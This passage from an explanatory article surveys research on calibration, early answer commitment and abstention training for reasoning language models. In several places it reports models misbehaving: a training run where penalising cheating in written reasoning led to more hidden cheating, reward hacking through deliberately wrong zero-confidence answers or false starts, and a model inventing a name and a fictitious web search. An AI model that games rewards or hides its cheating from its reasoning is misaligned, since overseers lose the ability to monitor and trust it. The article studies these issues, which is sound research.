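Gai and colleagues also saw early commitment develop during training. They used Countdown, a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 936 from 467, 55 and 524 by calculating (467 + 524) − 55. When training rewarded only the outcome, a three-billion-parameter model sometimes stopped writing its reasoning and just gave an equation. When the researchers told such a model to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems, and its reasoning contained 169 flaws. A model that had kept writing its reasoning during training solved 98, with two flaws. The first model had apparently learned to find equations without written reasoning, and the text it produced on request had little to do with how it found them.

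### How progressive confidence shaping works

Having someone check every chain for flaws during training would be expensive. Forced answers need no outside judge, so Gai and colleagues used them to build a reward called progressive confidence shaping. It adds one term to GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same question.

For every response, the training program cuts the chain at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and forces ten answers at each point. It records the share that are right. "Confidence" here means this share, and not a confidence that the model states, which other training methods reward. The program multiplies the six shares by fixed weights and adds up the results:

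penalty = 0.5 × *c*₀ + 0.3 × *c*₂₀ + 0.1 × *c*₄₀ − 0.1 × *c*₆₀ − 0.3 × *c*₈₀ − 0.5 × *c*₁₀₀

Here *c*₄₀, for example, is the share of right answers when the program cuts the chain at 40%. The program then multiplies the penalty by a coefficient that sets its strength and subtracts the result from the response's advantage. The penalty rises with right answers in the first half of the chain and falls with right answers in the second half, and if it becomes negative, it increases the advantage.

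Suppose the shares rise through the chain: 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The penalty is 0.02 − 0.06 − 0.27 − 0.5 = −0.81. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Course of the forced answers | Shares of right answers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1 | −0.81 (a bonus) |
| Falling | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | +0.81 |
| Always right | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

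The last two are 0 because the weights add up to zero. In the earlier example of eight responses with two right, each right response had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With a coefficient of 1, a right response that reached the answer gradually now has an advantage of +2.54, and one that was right from the start stays at +1.73, so it is rewarded less but not penalized.

A response that is wrong from start to finish also stays at −0.58. This is an important gap in the method, because the training program compares early answers with the correct answer and so can't distinguish a model that kept one wrong answer from one that switched among several. If forced answers in the Mylopoulos chain gave 2005 at every point, the penalty would be 0. It would also be 0 if the chain ended in "I don't know" and 1993 never came up. The method can discourage a fixed wrong answer only indirectly,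 by making other ways of reasoning more common.

For a fact the model never learned, the extra term can make the problem worse. The earlier lucky guess at a date got an advantage of +2.65. If the model had written the date halfway through its chain, the forced answers might have been wrong up to 40% of the way through and right from 60% on. The penalty would then be −0.9, and subtracting it would raise the advantage to +3.55, both for the guess and for any imaginary CV that came before it. The method also doesn't specifically reward a gradual rise, since a sudden jump in the middle of the chain, as in this example, earns slightly more than the slow rise in the table.

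Gai and colleagues had practical reasons for comparing the forced early answers with the correct answer. The program that checks final answers can also check the forced ones, whereas deciding whether two equations amount to the same answer would take extra work. Comparing early answers with the model's own final answer, as in their analysis of flaws, would also give the full bonus to a model that gradually settled on a wrong answer. But their evidence linking early commitment to flaws is based on agreement with the model's final answer, which the reward doesn't measure.

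The correct answer also provides a training signal when ordinary GRPO provides none. If all eight responses are right, their ordinary GRPO advantages are zero, but the bonus still favours those whose answers depended on their reasoning. If all eight are wrong, a chain that came close to the right answer in its second half and then moved away from it can still earn some credit.

### What the training achieved

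Gai and colleagues compared the method with ordinary GRPO on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems from DAPO, keeping only those the untrained model solved less than 40% of the time, and multiple-choice science questions from SciQA.

| Test | Model | Ordinary GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Countdown, easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
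| SciQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| DAPO, hard problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| AIME 2025, solved at least once in 64 attempts | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The gain on hard Countdown is much larger than the others, partly because ordinary training did so badly there. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the ordinary model solved only 24.0%, so it was failing repeatedly on the same problems. With shaping, the model solved 81.2% in the same number of attempts. The share of chains with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%, and among chains that reached the right answer it fell from 23.5% to 9.2%.

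Elsewhere the gains are about 2 to 7 points. On AIME, the difference between 36.7% and 43.3% is two of 30 problems.

Some of the improvement on Countdown comes from the credit the method gives wrong responses for coming close, rather than from discouraging early commitment. To separate the two effects, Gai and colleagues applied the extra term only to responses with the right final answer. Accuracy on hard Countdown still rose by 24.0 points, to about 43%, which is a little over half of the original gain. They attribute this part to the penalty on premature confidence. But most right responses probably receive a bonus under this rule, which makes right answers count for more in training. That alone could help on a task where right answers are rare. Testing a version that gives every right answer the same bonus, whether the model settled on it early or late, would show how much the timing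 matters.

Gai and colleagues also suggest why hard problems benefit most. The model seldom produces a chain that builds up to the right answer on these problems, so an outcome reward has few good examples to reinforce. This may be why hard problems don't discourage snap answers as much as one might expect, even though such answers usually fail.

They also argue, on weaker evidence, that larger models are more prone to commit early and gain more from the method. On SciQA, the gains were 4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points from the smallest to the largest model, so they did not rise steadily with size. The 8B model also started from a lower score than the 4B model, so it had more room to improve. Larger Qwen3 models did settle earlier on science questions even before reinforcement learning, but they may just know more of the answers without having to reason.

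The models had to answer in all these tests, so more frequent abstention can't explain the gains. The method changed how the models reached their answers. However, none of the tests combines recalling a fact from memory with the option of declining to answer. SciQA comes closest, but it lists the possible answers, so a model can often reason its way to the right one. It's unclear whether the training would reduce invented support on a question like the one about Mylopoulos, and the way the penalty is calculated gives little reason to expect that it would.

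### Better reasoning or better-looking reasoning

Rewarding or penalizing a chain of thought may change what a model writes more than what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which a penalty for cheating on tasks accidentally covered the written reasoning. Words about cheating became 61% rarer, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

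Progressive confidence shaping is less exposed to this problem, because it scores the answers a model gives when cut short and ignores the wording of the chain. A model can't get from 19.1% to 61.1% on Countdown by phrasing its reasoning more carefully. It could still learn to satisfy the reward in unwanted ways, such as opening with irrelevant text or false starts so that early forced answers come out wrong, then doing the real work afterwards. The lower number of flaws is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because a language model counted them by reading the text.

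In one test of whether the chains had become more candid, Gai and colleagues added misleading hints to mathematics problems and checked how often the model mentioned them. With shaping, the rate rose from 15.2% to 22.2% of chains on AIME problems, and from 5.4% to 8.2% on a set of harder arithmetic problems. The model still left the hint out of most chains.

### Rewarding steps that agree across samples

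Rewards can also depend on individual factual claims in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) start from errors a model makes about facts it knows. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 problems from a dataset for training mathematical reasoning. Whenever its answer was wrong, a larger model located the mistaken step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct about the fact in a separate question, without the rest of the reasoning.

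The model answered 33.7% of the problems wrongly. In about two thirds of these cases, it got the fact right when asked separately. It lacked the knowledge in only about one in nine, and the rest were contradictions within the chain. Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled the model. The chain about The Ark may be another example. However, the test may overstate the problem, because a model that gets a fact right only half the time would often pass the separate question by luck.

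Their training method, SSC-GRPO, relies on the idea that such an error is unlikely to appear in every attempt. The model generates eight responses to each question, and a program splits each response into steps. For each step, the same model labels each of the other seven responses as supporting it (+1), contradicting it (−1) or doing neither (0). The program multiplies each value by 0.8 if the other response reached the correct answer and by 0.2 if it didn't, then adds the results. For example, if two correct responses support a step, three incorrect ones contradict it and two are neutral, the step scores 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0.

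SSC-GRPO uses these scores to shift a response's advantage slightly towards the steps with more agreement. In a response with a positive advantage, a step one standard deviation above that response's average gets 5% more, and a step one standard deviation below gets 5% less. No step can gain or lose more than 20%, so the imaginary CV in a lucky guess, which would otherwise get +2.65, still gets at least +2.12.

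After this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 72.2% of the problems, up from 66.3%. Errors about facts the model got right when asked separately fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all problems, which accounts for almost all of the improvement. Errors from missing knowledge fell only slightly, from 3.8% to 3.2%.

The gains over ordinary GRPO were small on benchmarks of factual accuracy. For the same model, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 55.3% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and from 17.8% to 19.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. The comparisons made training take about 40% longer.

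Comparing chains can't expose an error that a model makes every time. If all eight chains about Mylopoulos claimed that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, each would support the others and the claim would get the highest possible score. If one chain correctly gave an earlier date, the other seven would contradict it and it would get the lowest score. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b gave different years for his fellowship in its two runs, so comparing the runs would have cast doubt on all of them. But it wouldn't have revealed the correct year, 1993.

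Hu and colleagues also tested FSPO, which rewards reasoning steps according to outside knowledge, so it can catch an error that all eight responses share. Even so, it did better than SSC-GRPO only with the two Qwen3 models on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. It did worse with Llama3-8B on HaluEval and with all three models on TruthfulQA.

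## Training a model to state its confidence and act on it

Progressive confidence shaping and SSC-GRPO reward how a model arrives at its answer, but neither requires the model to state its confidence. If gpt-oss-20b had answered "2005, with 15% confidence" to the question about John Mylopoulos, the invented CV would have done little harm, because a reader or a program could have discarded the answer. This only works if the stated confidence is calibrated, and an outcome reward doesn't train the model to calibrate it.

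Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its chain of thought and its answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong with them, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. A program scores the response:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. The first term is the ordinary outcome reward. The second is the Brier penalty, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

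Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |

When an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.3 gives the highest average reward. Stating 1 gives the highest reward when the answer is right, but the losses in the other 70% of cases outweigh those gains.

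If an answer has chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². Damani and colleagues prove two properties that follow from this formula. For any answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. When the confidence is accurate, the average reward is *p*², so the answer most likely to be right earns the most.

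The second property depends on the form of the reward. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When the researchers trained a model with only this penalty, its accuracy fell to zero. A logarithmic penalty has a similar weakness even when the reward also includes correctness. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 30% would score −0.31 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. In a toy task of predicting the next of five possible outcomes, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, but this did not happen on real questions.

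The proof shows which response earns the highest reward, but not that training will produce it. The reward also affects the chain of thought only indirectly. A lucky guess at a date, backed by an imaginary CV and 90% confidence, still earns 0.99. But if only one in eight such guesses is right, the other seven each lose 0.81, and the average reward is about −0.59. At 10% confidence, the same guesses would average slightly above zero. Training therefore discourages invented support when it leads to high stated confidence, but a model that invents a CV and then reports 10% confidence is not penalized on average.

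### Calibration inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. Answering a question normally requires two of the paragraphs. The researchers left out one of these two in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model often had to judge incomplete evidence. They trained a second version on 15,000 mathematics problems.

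The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, with each group weighted by its size. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy, same domain | Calibration error, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | Calibration error, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
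| HotpotQA | Outcome only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Outcome only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The model trained on HotpotQA with the outcome reward almost always stated a confidence close to 100%. Its calibration error in the table, 0.37, is what a model would get if it always stated 100% and was right 63% of the time. In other domains, this training made calibration slightly worse, while RLCR halved the original error of 0.40.

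The results were similar for OLMo-2-7B. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23, though it did better in other domains, where the error was 0.17 with RLCR and 0.29 without it.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On SimpleQA, where both versions trained on HotpotQA got about 12% of the questions right, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.88 to 0.34, but its stated confidence was still far too high. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR did worse than the outcome reward, with an error of 0.30 against 0.09. Both models got about 91% of those questions right, so the outcome-reward model was close to its actual accuracy when it stated nearly 100% confidence every time.

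A model can also have a low calibration error without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time could state 60% for every question and have no calibration error. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The outcome-only model did no better than chance, at 50%. RLCR reached 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on average in other domains, but only 60% on SimpleQA.

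One SimpleQA question is who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The outcome-only model answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence. In its analysis, the model wrote that this is not a well-known name in oceanography and that the society's website and other reliable sources don't name the winner. Its low confidence was sensible, but it had invented the name, and it had also invented a fruitless search, since it had no access to any website.

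The model could also be confident in answers that contradict each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The sum stayed near 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, which is inconsistent when only one answer can be correct.

RLCR hardly changed accuracy in the training domain, so it mainly improves how a model rates its answers. The ratings can still help choose between answers. When the researchers sampled many responses, weighting each vote by its stated confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote. They argue that a fixed reward for abstaining is less informative because it only teaches a model to judge whether its confidence is above one level.

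### A threshold for answering

Someone still has to decide how confident a model must be before it answers. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, each question includes the required confidence level, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*.

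With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2, but that fits a threshold of two thirds.) A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. With a 70% chance it should decline, because the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score. A threshold of 0 gives the usual benchmark scoring, in which wrong answers lose no points.

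Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for answering whenever the chance of being right is above the threshold, whatever that threshold is. The model doesn't have to state a number. A tester can run the same questions at several thresholds and compare how many answers are right and wrong at each. Stating the threshold also makes leaderboards fairer. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on which penalty the tester chose. With a stated threshold, a single model can adapt and do best at every level.

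### Training a model to follow thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to state its confidence and act on it, using mathematics problems.

The most direct method failed. It gave each training problem a random confidence threshold, stated the threshold in the prompt, and applied the matching penalty to wrong answers. In tests, the model declined to answer about as often at low thresholds as at high ones. It declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, so its accuracy tended to be lower than after ordinary training.

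In the second approach, the model states its confidence, and a program withholds the answer if that confidence is below a threshold *t*. During training, the reward is an average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To keep the reward bounded, Wu and colleagues rescaled the points so that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores 2*t* − 1. Answering still breaks even with abstaining when the chance of being right is *t*.

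For example, if the model states a confidence of 0.6, the program gives the answer at every threshold up to 0.6 and abstains at every higher one. Averaged over equally likely thresholds, the reward is 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, the same as for a confidence of 0.6 in the RLCR example. This averaging gives exactly the RLCR reward for any stated confidence, so one training run can prepare a model for any threshold a user might choose. Another version gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

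The third approach takes the confidence from a second network instead of having the model state it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm the researchers mostly used, trains this network, called a critic, to predict how much reward a response will get. They used the critic's prediction at the end of the response as the confidence.

In testing, the models answered questions from BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and from SimpleQA, which is unrelated to the training data. The calibration error is a smoothed variant of the one Damani and colleagues used.

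| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.82 |
| Trained to state its confidence | 39.5% | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.46 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 3.1% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.10 |

Ordinary PPO training gave 36.1% accuracy on BeyondAIME and a calibration error of 0.56, so the new reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The small model was also better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, giving the right answer higher confidence in 90% of pairs, compared with 71% for GPT-5.

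Errors on BeyondAIME fall quickly as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0, the model answers everything and gets 60.5% of the problems wrong. Wu and colleagues report that at a threshold of 0.5, it either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 78.2% of the problems, so it gave wrong answers to at most 21.8%. At a threshold of 1, it gives no wrong answers.

The same calculation for SimpleQA is much less encouraging. At a threshold of 0.5, only 54.0% of the decisions were correct. Since the model knew just 5.8% of the answers, it must have answered between 40% and 46% of all questions wrongly, compared with between 80% and 86% before training. Training therefore roughly halved the errors, but at most about one in nine of the remaining answers was right, and at least half should have been right at that threshold.

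Wu and colleagues describe this calibration as comparable to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were 0.31 and 0.45. But a model that is right on 5.8% of the questions would have an error of about 0.06 if it always stated a confidence of 0. Wu and colleagues also conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. Some of that skill did carry over from mathematics, since the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in 70% of pairs, up from 56%. However, its confidence was still far too high for the new domain. The critic's prediction, which was the best calibrated on BeyondAIME, carried over even less well.

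Rating confidence in each step could be more useful against invented support than rating the whole answer. Wu and colleagues had the model rate every step of its solution. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so they rewarded the model as if its lowest step rating were its confidence in the answer. This encourages it to give the weakest step a low rating. After training, the model rated the sound step above the faulty one in 79% of pairs, up from 62%. But the ratings cover only the final solution, not the chain of thought, where gpt-oss-20b cited its imaginary CV.

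The critic assigns a value to every token in the chain, but this value fell when the model detected a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it. In the Mylopoulos chain, the model never detected a contradiction with its false claim about 2001, so a critic might have given no warning.

### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt, not the model. The prompt asks for a confidence with each answer and states the payoffs, which in the main experiment are +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected payoff than saying "I don't know" when confidence is above 70%, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The prompt also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

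Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. They tested three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The shares in the table are out of all questions.

| Model | Wrong, plain prompt | Wrong, I-CALM | Right, plain prompt | Right, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 20% | 45% | 36% |
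| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 23% | 56% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 23% | 31% | 22% |

All three models gave far fewer wrong answers, with a smaller drop in right ones. Counting its best guesses, GPT-5 mini was right on about 45% of the questions with either prompt. I-CALM changed which answers the model gave but did not improve them.

Only telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain was a cruder method. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions, and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

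In a tougher comparison, Zong and colleagues tested I-CALM against a simple confidence cut-off. They asked for a confidence with each answer, without announcing payoffs, and kept only the most confident answers, as many as I-CALM had given. They report that I-CALM's abstentions were on average 28.7% better targeted, by a measure that counts both withheld errors and retained right answers. This average combines gains of 78% for Llama-3-8B and 16% for Gemini with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of the given answers were wrong with the cut-off, compared with 36% with I-CALM.

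The models also didn't use the announced payoffs to calculate when to answer, and the payoffs seem to work instead as a general hint to be careful. Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, apparently in a version without the principles. A model that calculated its expected score would then answer only when more than 99% sure. GPT-5 mini still answered 69% of the questions, and the share of those answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When the researchers offered 40 points for "I don't know" and only 1 for a right answer, it declined more often but still answered roughly four in ten questions.

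Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' first approach, even training with explicit penalties did not make a model follow the threshold in its prompt. Given the results of both studies, a developer who needs a particular error rate would do better to apply a cut-off to the model's stated confidence and check that cut-off on questions like those the model will face.

The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't show whether prompting or training works better. Damani and colleagues made that comparison within one model, but only for calibration. Prompting the outcome-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with the Brier penalty reduced the error to 0.09 without the analysis and to 0.03 with it. Anyone can use prompting on a commercial model, and it can be enough to withhold many wrong answers. Training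 is the better way to get confidence scores that match the model's accuracy, at least on questions like those in the training data.

### Confidence at the end of a long chain

In both methods, the model states its confidence after it has finished reasoning. If it has just written a thousand tokens arguing that the answer is 2005, high confidence may reflect that argument rather than knowledge of the fact.

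This problem is clearest when researchers measure confidence by the probability a model gives to the words of its answer. Damani and colleagues tried this with their outcome-only model and got a calibration error of 0.36 on HotpotQA. They explain that the model usually commits to an answer during its reasoning, so it then gives the answer's words a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. On SimpleQA the error was 0.85, and right answers tended to have slightly lower probabilities than wrong ones.

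Other researchers measure confidence before the reasoning ends. After a long chain, the probability of the final answer can be so close to 100% that *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes the model answer early, at 95% of the chain for some datasets. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compares successive stretches of the chain with the answer options on graduate-level science questions. The last stretch was closest to the option the model was about to choose, whether or not that option was correct. The stretch just before it better indicated whether the answer was correct.

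It is less clear whether longer reasoning also raises the confidence that a model states. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues mathematically that it does. A model picks a hypothesis at the start, each later token tends to support it, and the stated confidence grows with that support. The chance of being right stays the same because it depends only on the first pick. This describes the Mylopoulos chain well, but the argument assumes that the model never abandons its first hypothesis, and that assumption needs testing.

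Experiments have linked longer reasoning to both higher and lower confidence estimates. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements from the UN's climate panel. It overestimated their confidence by 6 points without thinking and by 21.3 points with a budget of 384 tokens. However, this task tested the model's estimates of experts' confidence, not its confidence in its own answers. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning chains went with lower stated confidence on problems with several correct solutions. Looking for more solutions may alert a model to ones it has missed, a cue that is absent when the question asks for a single date.

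The chains that Zhao and colleagues collected from gpt-oss-20b can't settle the matter, because the researchers did not ask the model for a number.

### What trained confidence measures

RLCR could in principle correct the problem. If chains that settle on an answer early are wrong more often, the reward would favour stating a lower confidence after such chains, and a model could learn to do so. It would first have to distinguish a well-founded answer from one it has merely repeated.

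*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. It tested ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models predicted their accuracy before answering, and they answered without a chain of thought.

The researchers compared the predictions with accuracy and output consistency. Accuracy was the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measured how strongly the model favours any one option, and was calculated as 1 minus the normalized entropy that Wan and colleagues used to measure prior belief. If a model gives one of five options 90% and each of the others 2.5%, its consistency is 0.71 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 90% if that option is correct and 2.5% if it is wrong.

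Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, even though the test questions came from topics outside the training data. (Part of the difference may come from the method, since the researchers read the trained confidence from the models' internal states instead of asking for a number.)

In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the trained confidence followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. With four options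 per question, it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence also switched to following consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence reflected consistency more the further a question was from the training data. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how often it is right on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could. On other topics, it can rely only on the strength of its belief, which can be just as strong when the belief is false.

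This could explain why the gains from RLCR and from Wu and colleagues' training shrink so much on SimpleQA, but neither study measured consistency, so it remains a guess. When the model states its confidence also matters. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b wavered between several years, so it probably had no strong preference before reasoning, and a confidence based on consistency would have been low then. By the end of the high-effort chain, it clearly favoured 2005, and the same kind of confidence would have been high. Asking for confidence before the chain begins, or comparing several separate chains, might avoid some of this inflation. But on problems that need working out, an early estimate would miss what the reasoning adds.

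No study appears to have measured calibration separately on reasoning chains that committed early to a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) comes close, using multiple-choice questions about images. On questions the model got wrong, the correct option had a slightly higher average score than the wrong one before the reasoning began (0.285 against 0.268). By a quarter of the way through, the wrong option scored higher, and it stayed higher until the end. These scores show when the model settled on an answer, but not whether its confidence was calibrated.

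The missing test would be fairly simple to run with the forced early answers that Gai and colleagues used. Researchers could group an RLCR model's reasoning chains by how early the answer stopped changing, then compare stated confidence with accuracy in each group. The groups would have to include right answers as well as wrong ones, because accuracy among wrong answers alone is zero, so any confidence would look too high. If the early group were clearly more overconfident than the late one, the training would have failed to correct for early commitment.

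## Rewarding "I don't know": the training of the Beam model

When a model states its confidence, someone else still has to decide whether to use the answer. Developers can also train the model to make that decision itself, by rewarding it for saying "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. The AI company Reflection did this with Beam, a large open-weight model it announced in October 2026.

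### How reasoning training discourages abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions a model should not answer outright, such as those that have no known answer, leave out a detail the answer depends on, or contain a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer these questions. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models get much of their training.

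Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that this 24% is an average over only two pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. That is reasonable evidence that the effect exists but weak evidence of its size.

According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to decline unsolvable ones.

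Ravikumar argues that training selects against declining if it rewards right answers and gives nothing for "I don't know". The arithmetic supports a slightly narrower claim. An outcome reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so declining is at a disadvantage only when another response to the same question was right. The model therefore learns to answer questions it has a chance of getting right, and this habit then has to generalize to questions where it has no chance.

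Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *TruthRL* that Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer about 15% of the questions in four factual benchmarks before training, and none after reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers.

Ravikumar also draws on a theorem that Bastounis and colleagues proved in 2024. It concerns an idealized program that always answers and can solve every rewording of any problem it can solve. Such a program must give wrong answers infinitely often on some classes of problems, including some in basic arithmetic. To avoid this, a program must, in effect, compute when to say "I don't know".

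The theorem does not cover rewards or training. Ravikumar does not apply it to current models, because they don't achieve that kind of consistency. Ravikumar also doesn't equate the theorem's "I don't know" with an ordinary confidence cut-off. Its link to the training of language models is therefore an analogy, and the case against outcome rewards has to be based on the arithmetic and on experiments like Wei and colleagues'.

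Telling a model that errors are penalized may not be enough to undo the habit. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, and announced penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At the highest penalty, a model that declined every question would have scored far better. Zong and colleagues' prompt worked better, but it did more than announce a penalty, and their questions were about obscure facts.

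### Teaching Beam to decline

Reflection first trained two specialized versions of Beam, one for coding, mathematics and tool use and the other for conversation and reliability. It then trained the final model to imitate both. The abstention training, which Reflection calls knowledge calibration, made up about 3% of the second version's reinforcement learning tasks.

A program generated short factual questions from web documents in Beam's pretraining data. They covered, for example, the year the photographer Herman Leonard opened his own studio in Greenwich Village (1948) and the name of the Texas newspaperman who invented "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). The model had to answer from memory, and although it had seen the facts in pretraining, it may not have retained them. Reflection removed questions that had several valid answers, had answers that change over time, or rested on false premises.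 This made grading reliable but left several of AbstentionBench's question types out of the training.

Before the reinforcement learning, Beam rarely declined, which is a problem because this kind of training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows. Reflection has a simple equation for how fast a behaviour spreads:

change in log-odds per step ∝ *g* × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and *g* is how many standard deviations their reward is above that of the other responses. The log-odds are the logarithm of π ÷ (1 − π). The product π × (1 − π) is about 0.01 if the model declines 1% of the time and 0.25 if it declines half the time, so abstention spreads about 25 times as fast in the second case for the same advantage in reward. If the model never declines, the product is 0 and the rate stays at zero. Reflection used the equation to forecast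 unwanted behaviours, and a related equation for the reward itself predicted gains across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79.

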